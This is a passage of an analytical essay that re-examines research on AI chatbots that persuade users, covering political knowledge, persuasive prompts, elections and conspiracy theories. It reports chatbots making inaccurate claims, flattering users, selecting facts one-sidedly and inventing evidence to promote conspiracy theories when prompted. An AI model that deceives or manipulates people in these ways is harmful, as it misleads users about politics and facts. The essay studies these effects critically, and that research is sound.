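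One of the false statements was that renewable energy is more than twice as expensive as fossil fuels. Suppose people's average agreement with it starts at 4.0 on the seven-point scale and falls to 3.6 after they research the topic with the default chatbot. Agreement would end up 0.5 lower, at 3.1, with a chatbot prompted to argue for green policies, and 0.5 higher, at 4.1, with one prompted to argue against them.

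| Hypothetical group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default chatbot | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Persuader for green policies | 4.0 | 3.1 | −0.9 |
| Persuader against green policies | 4.0 | 4.1 | +0.1 |
| Both persuaders, in equal numbers | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

The choice of persuader made a difference of a whole point, and half of the persuaded users believed the false statement more than when they started. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows would miss this and conclude that persuasion had no effect. The statistical model that Luettgau and colleagues describe compares prompted with unprompted chatbots and has no term for the side the persuader took, so an effect like this would not show up in their estimate.

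Opposite effects can also cancel within a single person, because the researchers measured political knowledge with a questionnaire that contains true and false statements suiting each side of an issue. The following four statements are about immigration.

| | Suits a persuader for less immigration | Suits a persuader for more |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as true | Housing asylum seekers costs more than £8 million a day | European migrants have recently paid more in tax than they received in benefits |
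| Counted as false | Most migrants struggle to speak English | Migration has no discernible effect on house prices |

Say that a persuader for less immigration raises somebody's agreement with both statements on the left by 0.5 and lowers their agreement with both on the right by 0.5. Their average agreement with the two true statements stays the same, and so does their average agreement with the two false ones. Their political knowledge has not changed, although they now believe more strongly that most migrants struggle to speak English. A persuader for the other side would also leave their score unchanged. Adding a term for the persuader's stance would therefore not be enough if the outcome were still political knowledge. The researchers would also have to label each statement by the side it suits, and then calculate

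stance effect = change in agreement with statements that suit the persuader's side − change in agreement with statements that suit the other side

In this example the stance effect is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0, while the effect on political knowledge is zero. The full questionnaire is not perfectly balanced between the sides, so the effects would cancel less completely in practice. Since the team knows which stance it assigned to each person, it could do this analysis without another trial.

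The sycophantic chatbot raises a similar difficulty. If it reinforces Ruth's doubts about climate change and Colin's concern about it, Ruth might become less accurate and Colin more accurate. The average effect on knowledge would then depend on how many people like Ruth were in the sample. A better test would be whether people came to believe more strongly in the false statements that suited their existing opinions.

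The persuasive and sycophantic prompts may also have had opposite effects that cancelled out. Luettgau and colleagues report a single coefficient for the two prompts combined. A chatbot told to persuade with true information might well teach people more than the default chatbot, because it keeps bringing up facts, while a sycophantic one might teach them less. If the persuasive prompt added 0.12 to the gain from research and the sycophantic prompt subtracted 0.06, the average across two equal groups would be 0.03, which is what the trial found. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the single coefficient can't rule it out.

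Effects that cancel out are part of the answer if we want to know whether a random mixture of persuaders would make the public less informed overall. But real persuaders are unlikely to choose their position at random. If a party put a persuasive prompt into its campaign chatbot, the chatbot would argue for the same side with everybody, and its effects would add up.

The trial also measured people's political opinions, which are closer to what the persuader was trying to change. An analysis of these opinions would also need a stance term, because conservative and progressive persuaders would push the same opinions in opposite directions. The researchers' measure of extremism does not depend on direction in the same way, but it has other faults, as does their measure of trust.

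### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The estimate of 0.03 is small, but its credible interval runs from −0.06 to 0.12, wider than the ±0.05 range that the researchers had set as negligible. Luettgau and colleagues note that the interval encloses this range, called the region of practical equivalence. Under the usual rule, which the psychologist John Kruschke sets out in *Just published* (2018), an effect counts as negligible only if the whole interval falls inside the region. This interval extends beyond the region at both ends, so the result is inconclusive under this rule.

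The interval has to lie inside the region because smaller samples give wider intervals. A trial with twenty participants would almost certainly produce an interval that enclosed the region, whatever the prompts did. If that counted as evidence of no effect, smaller trials would be more likely to provide such evidence.

If we assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is roughly a 63% probability that the effect is negligible (between −0.05 and 0.05), a 33% probability that it is above 0.05 and a 4% probability that it is below −0.05. A negligible effect is therefore more likely than not, but the trial falls well short of establishing one.

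If a positive number means that people learned more from the prompted chatbots, the interval runs from a loss of 0.06, which is 23% of the 0.26 benefit from research in the first trial, to a gain equal to 46% of that benefit. The methods section suggests this reading because it describes the comparison as prompting strategy against an unprompted model, but it doesn't state how the numbers were coded. If the sign is reversed, the trial is compatible with a loss of up to 46% of the benefit.

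Either way, the trial is evidence against large losses in learning. A prompt that cancelled out the benefit of research would have had an effect of around −0.26, far outside the interval. The evidence is much weaker against a smaller loss, such as people learning a fifth less than they otherwise would.

A different choice of region would change the verdict. *rope_range*, a function for the statistical language R, offers a default for models that work in log-odds. It starts from a common convention that treats effects below 0.1 standard deviations as negligible, and multiplies by π/√3 to convert them:

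0.1 × π/√3 ≈ 0.18

The default region of −0.18 to 0.18 would be too wide here. It would contain the trial's whole interval, so the researchers could call the effect negligible, but the total benefit of people's research was only 0.26. A prompt that reduced this benefit by 0.18 would remove 69% of it and still count as harmless. Even the researchers' narrower limit of 0.05 is 19% of the benefit, which some people would consider too much to ignore.

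Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, object that the rule's conclusion can depend on the units used to express the effect. The rule uses an interval made up of the values with the highest probability density, and these values can change when the units do. That matters most when the interval ends close to the edge of the negligible region, but it would probably make no difference here. Expressed as multipliers on the odds, the trial's interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.13 and the negligible region from about 0.95 to 1.05, so the interval still extends past the region at both ends, and much further at the top.

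A larger trial could have settled the matter. Luettgau and colleagues say they chose a sample similar to those of other studies without doing a formal power analysis, which calculates how many people a study needs to detect a given effect. An interval's width usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the distance from the estimate to either end from 0.09 to 0.05 would have taken about 3.2 times as many people, or 5,500. Even then, the interval would fit inside the region only if the estimate were exactly zero. If the estimate stayed at 0.03, the distance would have to fall to 0.02, which would take nearly 35,000 people.

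### Statements with doubtful labels

The questionnaire also relied on the researchers' decisions about which of its 64 statements were true. Most of these decisions seem reasonable, but some are doubtful, including those about the share of energy from renewables and the scientific dispute about lockdowns.

The most awkward example is in the immigration questions. The researchers counted it as true that most studies find that non-EU migrants cost the UK economy more than they add to it, and as false that such migrants "are thought to make a net positive contribution". These are almost the same question. Studies of the subject often measure taxes and public spending, which is narrower than the economy, and their results depend on which migrants and years they include. For example, a highly paid engineer and a newly arrived refugee, both from outside the EU, are likely to affect the public finances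 very differently.

A truthful persuader could get its users into trouble here. Suppose that it argues for immigration and accurately points out that some groups of non-EU migrants pay more in tax than they cost. The user's agreement with the "true" statement falls by 0.5 and their agreement with the "false" one rises by 0.5. Since each is one of eight statements of its kind on immigration, the user's political knowledge falls by

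0.5/8 + 0.5/8 = 0.125 points

even though the chatbot told them nothing false. A persuader on the other side could raise the score by the same amount with equally selective facts. Because the researchers assigned the stance at random, such errors should roughly cancel out in the average. They would matter a good deal more in an analysis that compared the two sides, which is the analysis needed to detect persuasion.

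Several climate statements have similar problems:

- The researchers counted it as true that the Arctic is expected to be ice-free by 2030. Projections of this kind usually concern the end of summer, and most of them give later dates.
- They counted it as true that the Earth was about five degrees warmer some 100,000 years ago. Parts of the Arctic were several degrees warmer during the last warm period between ice ages, but the world as a whole was probably only around one degree warmer than before industrialisation.
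- One "true" statement gives an official estimate of the cost of reaching net zero by 2030, although the UK's legal target is 2050.
- One "false" statement is that an estimated 100,000 people died from heat in 2022. It doesn't say where, so a participant could not know which figure to look up.

Doubtful labels could also hide a real difference between the prompts. If the default chatbot tended to correct a doubtfully labeled statement while the sycophant let the user's opinion stand, the sycophant might score better on the questionnaire for being less accurate. The team could check how much this matters by rerunning the analysis without the disputed statements.

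### The missing comparison with search

The second trial had no search group, so Luettgau and colleagues had to combine two comparisons to claim that prompted chatbots inform people as well as search engines do. The first trial compared default chatbots with search engines, and the second compared prompted chatbots with default ones.

Medical researchers often face the same problem when two drugs have each been tested against a third but never against each other. *Simulation evaluation of statistical properties of methods* describes the standard solution, known as Bucher's method, which uses the shared treatment as a bridge. Here the bridge is the default chatbot, and the estimates add up:

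(prompted − search) = (prompted − default) + (default − search) = 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05

The uncertainty grows too, because an error in either trial affects the total. In Bucher's method the variances add, which for bell-shaped uncertainty means that we can square the distance from each estimate to the end of its interval, add the squares and take the square root:

√(0.09² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.14

This gives an interval from about −0.09 to 0.19. The table applies the equivalence rule to all three comparisons.

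| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval | Region of ±0.05 | Region of ±0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default chatbot against search, first trial | 0.02 | −0.09 to 0.13 | undecided | negligible |
| Prompted against default chatbot, second trial | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.12 | undecided | negligible |
| Prompted chatbot against search, both trials combined | 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.19 | undecided | undecided |

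The combined interval is slightly too wide to fit within even the generous default region. If we again take 0.26 as the benefit of research, the interval is compatible with people learning anywhere from 35% less to 73% more from a prompted chatbot than from a search engine. If the sign in the second trial is reversed, the interval becomes −0.15 to 0.13, and the largest loss compatible with it rises to 58%.

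The calculation also assumes that each treatment has the same relative effect in both groups of people, which *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons* describes as an assumption of the standard method. That is fairly plausible here, because the team recruited both samples in the UK through Prolific and used the same issues and statements. It is less clear that the chatbot condition linking the two trials was the same in both. The first trial's chatbot users had GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral, while everybody in the second had GPT-4o. The researchers saw the same pattern for all three, but if GPT-4o did slightly better or worse against search than the others, the result would be off by that amount. Log-odds from two separately fitted models may also not be perfectly comparable, since their size depends partly on how much people's answers vary.

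These uncertainties limit what we can learn from the trial about small or one-sided effects. But even a loss of 0.15, the worst figure in either version of the calculation, would leave somewhat more than 40% of the benefit of research. So people who researched these issues with a prompted GPT-4o were very probably better informed afterwards on average, at least as measured by the questionnaire, even though one of the prompts openly asked for flattery and included no instruction to be accurate.

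## What an instruction to persuade changes

If half of a trial's persuaders argue for each side, their effects can cancel out in the average. Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025) avoided this by measuring every change of opinion relative to the position the chatbot argued for, so a move toward that position counted as persuasion whether it was left-wing or right-wing.

The researchers ran three studies in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 models and 707 political positions. The 76,977 participants came from 42,357 Prolific accounts, so some people were counted more than once. Each participant rated statements about an issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then discussed the issue with a chatbot prompted to persuade them, and everyone rated the statements again. People could leave the conversation after two turns and still be paid, but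 conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

The persuasive effect is the difference between these people's final opinions and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

### Eight persuasive prompts

In each conversation the model received one of eight prompts, chosen at random.

| Prompt | What it told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Basic | be as persuasive as possible, with no particular strategy |
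| Information | present a lot of facts and evidence |
| Deep canvassing | draw out the user's views and listen before arguing |
| Storytelling | share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree |
| Moral reframing | connect the position to the user's own moral values |
| Debate | combine rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
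| Mega | choose freely among all these strategies, or use none |

Deep canvassing and moral reframing come from research on how human campaigners change minds. A chatbot told to persuade Ruth, the climate doubter, to support net zero would use deep canvassing by asking about her energy bills and worries before making any argument. It might use moral reframing by presenting wind farms as a way for Britain to stop depending on foreign gas, if Ruth cared more about national independence than about the climate.

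The basic prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive, moved opinion by 8.34 points. The information prompt moved it by 10.60, the most of the eight prompts. The second-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points, while deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than the basic one. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such techniques may work better for human persuaders than for chatbots, perhaps because users find a chatbot less empathic.

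The 27% increase that the paper reports for prompting is the gap between these two prompts, divided by the effect of the basic one:

10.60 − 8.34 = 2.26 points

2.26 / 8.34 = 27%

In a direct comparison averaged across studies, chatbots moved people 2.29 points further with the information prompt than with the basic persuasion prompt (95% interval, 1.84 to 2.75). Someone who would have ended at 58 out of 100 after talking to the basic persuader would end at about 60 with the information prompt.

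Both prompts asked the chatbot to persuade, so the 2.3 points are the effect of adding advice on *how* to persuade. The paper includes no comparison with a default chatbot discussing the same issues, so we can't tell how much of the 8.3 points came from the instruction to persuade and how much would have come from any informative conversation about the subject.

### Prompting compared with training, personal data and model size

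The researchers also changed the models themselves. In one method, they trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, it scored at least 12 possible replies and picked the one it predicted would change the user's mind most. In another, supervised fine-tuning, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this produced no clear gain.

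The table compares the other changes. The last column divides the extra points by the starting effect.

| Change | Starting effect | Extra points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of the basic one | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Reward model added to two open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | about 8.6 | 3.5 | about 41% |
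| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

The paper's largest figure for training, 51%, probably comes from the smaller Llama model. Hackenburg and colleagues report in their preprint that the reward model raised that model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because a gain of 3 points is a large percentage of 6, comparing 51% with 27% exaggerates the advantage of training over prompting. Across both Llama models, the reward model added about as many points as the information prompt did, but it added far fewer on commercial models.

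OpenAI's own training made the biggest difference in the table. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. There is no sign that OpenAI intended this increase. The estimate for computing power is less certain for commercial models. Among models that companies had trained for release, the researchers found no reliable benefit from size, and the March 2025 GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were thought to be larger.

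Personal data helped least, with no method of using it adding more than a point. The models sometimes received the user's first rating and written explanation, and in later studies also details such as age, education and party. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction. In the much larger British studies, however, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 2.9 points further.

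To estimate what a determined campaigner could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations that looked most likely to persuade, based on the AI model, its training, the prompt and the use of personal data. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

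The researchers explain the information prompt's success in three steps. First, the prompt raises information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. These counts also serve as a manipulation check.

Second, denser conversations persuade more. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim went with a further 0.30 points of opinion change (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Density and persuasion were strongly correlated, at 0.77, but the strength of the correlation is quite uncertain because its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. The pattern also appeared when the researchers replaced the count of claims with participants' ratings of how much they had learned.

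Density is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a chatbot sound more confident or write at greater length. The reward model gives a rough test. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at 0.30 points each would be worth

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

The actual gain was 2.32 points, so most of it must have come from something else, unless a claim that the reward model selects is far more persuasive than an ordinary one. The researchers estimate that density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions, and 75% among models that companies had trained for release.

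Third, accuracy falls. A version of GPT-4o with web access rated each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of claims met this standard. The information prompt lowered that share most for the most persuasive models.

| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
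| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, all from the August 2024 GPT-4o, and their ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.84. They didn't check messages from the newer models, whose claims the automatic fact-checker rated inaccurate much more often.

Greater persuasion also came with lower accuracy in the 500 most promising conversations, which contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages for all conversations were 5.6 claims and 16% inaccurate.

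The false claims may have helped to persuade people, or they may have been a by-product of making so many claims, since a model that has to keep producing new facts for one side may run out of accurate ones. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the larger Llama model a version of the information prompt that told it to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Conditions with more inaccurate claims also weren't more persuasive once the researchers had allowed for the total number of claims.

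This evidence favours the by-product explanation, though users received the false claims whatever their cause. But the test of fabrication was weak. The instruction to make things up raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, when it should have raised it much more. Perhaps the model mostly ignored the instruction, in which case the experiment doesn't show how persuasive a chatbot that lied freely would be.

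### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Opinions about real candidates might be harder to change than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections by randomly assigning people a chatbot that campaigned for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which was instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to the person (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

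The researchers measured people's preferences on a scale from 0 (one candidate) to 100 (the other). The table shows how far apart the two groups ended up, after allowing for where they started. In Canada and Poland, the researchers instructed some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence.

| Election | Gap between the two groups | 95% interval | Gap when the chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
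| United States, Harris and Trump | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | not tested |
| Canada, Carney and Poilievre | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Poland, Trzaskowski and Nawrocki | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | 2.2 |

These gaps are between people who heard opposite sides, so they are not directly comparable with the figures from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose control group heard neither side. If the two chatbots in each country were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 5 points in Canada and Poland and 1.5 in the United States. Americans had presumably heard a great deal about Trump already. Lin and colleagues found a larger gap, 22.7 points, on a subject that gets less attention, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. That experiment was small, though, and the figure comes from 193 people who had no extreme view beforehand.

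Telling chatbots to avoid facts removed more than half of their persuasive effect in both Canada and Poland, which supports the idea that much of the effect comes from information. The instruction did not make them more accurate, and in Canada it lowered their accuracy scores by about 5 points out of 100. So accuracy does not always fall as persuasion rises. The trade-off that Hackenburg and colleagues found may apply mainly when a model is prompted to give more facts than it can reliably supply.

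Chatbots campaigning for the right-leaning candidate were also less accurate in all three countries, scoring lower by 22.5 points in the United States, about 6 in Poland and about 2 in Canada. The American gap appeared in other models too. When the researchers had 12 other models write opening replies to the same participants, all 12 were less accurate when arguing for Trump than for Harris. Vargiu and Nai conclude that persuasive chatbots can exploit imbalances in what the models "know", even when told to be truthful.

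However, the accuracy scores came from an AI fact-checker made by Perplexity, and examples in the paper show that it sometimes marked statements down for being one-sided. A campaigner could therefore lose marks without saying anything false. The fact-checker gave 20 out of 100 to a passage praising Trump's policy on school choice, partly because the passage left out the criticism that such policies take money from public schools. It gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's honesty, which it judged subjective and biased.

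The researchers checked the fact-checker for political bias by showing 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the group agreed with each verdict. The accuracy gap was large on Trump and Harris, but the Canadian gap was small, and on psychedelics the two sides were about equally accurate, so chatbots are not necessarily less accurate in general when they argue for the right.

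### The same prompt on later models

The information prompt did not keep its advantage with every later model. For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments with 19,145 people in August and November 2025. They used Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt and a plain instruction to persuade. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants.

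In the first experiment, the chatbots always argued for the tuition policy and against the higher minimum wage. In the second, they argued against the view each participant had stated beforehand. The table shows how many percentage points each chatbot added to the share of people taking its side, compared with people who had seen nothing political.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
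|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4, first experiment | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4, second experiment | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

These numbers count people who ended up on one side of a question, so they tend to look larger than average shifts on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who goes from mild opposition to mild support counts as having changed sides but may move only 20 points on that scale.

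Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The evidence is stronger for the harm to GPT. GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 points, well beyond its margin of error, and GPT-5 then lost more than twice as much. The gains for Claude and Grok are all small enough to be due to chance, although their direction was the same in both experiments. Averaged over all the models, the two prompts did about equally well.

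GPT-5 with the plain prompt was the most persuasive combination in the second experiment. It stood out for suggesting actions, such as signing a petition or calling a state representative. Across 4,790 conversations, chatbots that made more such suggestions also changed people's attitudes more, but relying heavily on named sources and numbers had almost no relation to persuasiveness. Neither finding establishes causation. A chatbot may well suggest signing a petition because the user has already been persuaded.

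So the two teams disagree about how much information matters. Chen, Kalla and Le suggest that the models differ, and that forbidding a chatbot to use facts, as Lin and colleagues did, may make it worse at conversation in general. The choice of issues could also matter. Many Americans have already heard the arguments about the minimum wage, so extra facts may add little. But Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707 positions, and their participants had probably never thought much about many of them. Chatbots persuaded people in all of these studies, but the best way to instruct them seems to vary with the model.

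### A month later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month. Their first study had used two sets of conversations with GPT-4o, with a further comparison group that read a short message from the model.

| Group | Effect at once | Effect after a month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of conversations | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Second set of conversations | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
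| 200-word message | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

A lasting change of 3 or 4 points is notable for a conversation of about nine minutes, but the conversation's advantage over the written message had almost disappeared. These figures combine all eight prompts, so they don't show whether the extra 2.3 points from the information prompt lasted any longer.

The American election experiment gives weaker evidence that the effect lasts. Lin and colleagues found that people whose preference changed by 10 points right after the conversation were still, on average, 3.4 points from where they started more than a month later. This figure reflects a correlation between each person's immediate change and their later one. When the researchers directly compared the groups who had talked to opposing chatbots, about a quarter of the original gap seemed to remain, but that remainder was too small to distinguish from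 zero.

### Why average knowledge can stay the same

These results may seem to contradict the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which prompts made little difference to political knowledge. They don't, even apart from the way opposing persuaders cancel out, because opinions and knowledge respond differently to the same claims. A persuader's claims all push opinion the same way, whether they are true or false. In a test of knowledge, true claims help and false ones hurt. If we suppose that a user believes everything and that every claim counts equally, then

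push on opinion = accurate claims + inaccurate claims

gain in knowledge = accurate claims − inaccurate claims

The March 2025 GPT-4o produced about 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and about 10 with the other prompts.

| | Other prompts | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims | 7.8 | 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| Push on opinion | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| Gain in knowledge | 5.6 | 6.0 |

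The information prompt makes the effect on opinion two and a half times as strong but leaves the gain in knowledge almost unchanged, because the user hears about eight more true claims and seven more false ones, which nearly cancel out on a test of knowledge. These numbers are only illustrative, since real users don't believe everything and extra claims probably matter less and less as a conversation goes on. But a persuasive prompt could work the same way, strongly affecting people's opinions while their average knowledge stays about the same.

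The persuasive prompt that Luettgau and colleagues used included a truth constraint, which may have limited the number of false claims. Their default chatbot was answering research questions, and its replies were probably already full of facts, so an instruction to persuade may not have made them much denser in information. Their questionnaire also covered a fixed list of statements, and a chatbot arguing its own case might never mention most of them.

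Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and did not test what people knew afterwards. Their fact-checking shows how many false claims participants heard, but not how many they came to believe.

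## Belief in false claims, and whether the persuader may lie

What a persuasive chatbot's system prompt allows it to say may affect whether people believe its false claims. For example, one chatbot might argue that the Moon landings happened. A second might argue that NASA faked them, but be allowed to use only true information. A third might also argue that they were faked, but be allowed to invent evidence, such as a confession by a film technician who never existed.

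A chatbot that has to use true information can still make a case that the Moon landings were a hoax. It can truthfully point out that the American government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, that the astronauts' photographs show a black sky without stars, and that NASA later lost its original recordings of the first moonwalk. It leaves out that a camera set for brightly lit ground can't pick up stars, and that copies of the television broadcast survived.

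Bayes' rule shows how badly such a selection can mislead. Suppose a user starts out undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, and considers each of the three facts twice as likely if the landings were fake. After hearing them, her odds in favour of a hoax are

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1

which is a probability of 89%. Now suppose the chatbot left out five independent facts that are each ten times as likely if the landings were real, such as the existence of Moon rocks that scientists in many countries have studied. If she had heard those too, her odds in favour of a hoax would have been

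8 / 10⁵ = 1 to 12,500

She reasons correctly from every fact she hears, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot has given her a fair sample of the evidence. The users in Batista and Griffiths' proof make the same mistake.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how far chatbots could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories. (Figures here are from the July 2026 version.) In four studies with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue, so that the researchers could test promotion and debunking on similar people, rather than promotion on sceptics and debunking on believers. An automated fact-checker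 classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In three of the studies, the system prompt allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, whichever side it took. In the other, the prompt required it to be truthful. Participants typically sent four or five messages and then rated the theory again. The table shows the results for GPT-4o with OpenAI's standard safeguards. An AI fact-checker gave each claim that supported the chatbot's side a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false.

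| Instruction to GPT-4o | Change in belief | Average accuracy score | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the theory, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| Debunk the theory, free to invent evidence | −12.9 | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Promote the theory, truth constraint | +4.6 | 85.6 | 5.9% |
| Debunk the theory, truth constraint | −11.0 | 89.9 | 4.0% |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a 3.6-point advantage for debunking to a 1.7-point advantage for promotion, so debunking was at most slightly more effective on average. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations when instructed to, and a version without safeguards gave similar results.

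The studies did not test a default chatbot, and the effect of the instruction to promote the theory might be larger when measured against one. If a default GPT-4o would have cast doubt on the theory, someone whose belief rose by 11.9 points might otherwise have become more sceptical. In the extreme case, where the default chatbot lowered belief as much as the debunking one did, the instruction to promote would account for a difference of nearly 25 points.

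Debunking produced more very large changes than promoting did. In the study of the version without safeguards, 16% of people who talked to a debunking chatbot moved at least 40 points in its direction, compared with 7% of those who talked to a promoting one. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot. But the scale probably explains some of the difference. Average belief before the conversation was 55, and a person who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

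Across the four studies, people who already trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Political identification and age did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed. *Just the Facts* (2026), by three of the same researchers, examined trust in AI in three debunking experiments with control groups. Each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with an effect roughly 1 to 3 points larger, depending on the experiment.

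People may also find false text from AI more believable than they used to. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises a meta-analysis of misinformation produced by generative AI, covering 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. In the more recent studies, people rated AI-written text as more accurate and credible, but were more sceptical of false images and videos. These ratings are weaker evidence of changed beliefs than the before-and-after ratings of a particular belief, because a person can find a text credible without changing their mind.

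### What the truth constraint changed

The truth constraint required GPT-4o always to use accurate and truthful arguments, and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion. Conversations averaged about 12 checkable claims, so a promoting chatbot went from roughly three false claims per conversation to fewer than one. GPT-4o could evidently recognise many of its own falsehoods. The constraint had little effect on debunking, because GPT-4o rarely used falsehoods to debunk even without it.

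Sometimes the constraint stopped GPT-4o from promoting the theory at all. In 14.8% of the conversations it did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If *x* is the average change in the other 85.2%, then

0.852*x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

which makes *x* about 7.8. Costello and colleagues say in their discussion that the constraint worked largely by making GPT-4o disobey, but this calculation gives a more even split. The constraint reduced the effect of promotion by just over 7 points. About 3.5 of those points came from weaker persuasion in conversations where GPT-4o did argue for the theory, and nearly 4 came from conversations where it didn't. The split is approximate, because GPT-4o may have been more willing to defend theories that had better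 evidence behind them.

It is less clear why GPT-4o persuaded less well even when it complied. Two findings cast doubt on the explanation that lies are more convincing than selected facts. In the study without the constraint, the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the overall average. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that false claims in themselves made chatbots more persuasive. The constraint may have changed GPT-4o's manner as well as its facts, for example by making it qualify its claims or mention evidence on the other side.

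The comparison also has two weaknesses. The researchers changed two things at once, removing the permission to invent evidence and adding the instruction to be truthful. A prompt with neither the permission nor the instruction would show how a chatbot behaves when its developer doesn't mention the truth, as many developers probably wouldn't. The researchers also tested the two prompts on separately recruited groups, whose average ages were about 59 and 48, rather than randomly assigning people to a truthful chatbot or one that could lie. But debunking worked about equally well in both groups, which makes it less likely that differences between the groups explain the difference in how well promotion worked.

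### What this means for the British trial

In the American studies, GPT-4o was 2.6 times as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories when it was free to invent evidence. Luettgau and colleagues found a null result in Britain, but their persuader had to be truthful, so the result doesn't show that a campaign without that constraint would also have no effect.

The American result is also a warning about persuaders that keep to the truth, since even these raised belief in mostly false theories by 4.6 points. The British trial could easily have missed an effect of that size. Its persuader had no particular false statement to promote, and the questionnaire averaged people's answers over eight false statements on each issue. A rise of 4.6 points out of 100 would be about 0.27 points on the seven-point British scale. If the persuader had this effect on one false statement and none on the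 other seven, average agreement with false statements would rise by only

0.27 / 8 ≈ 0.03 points

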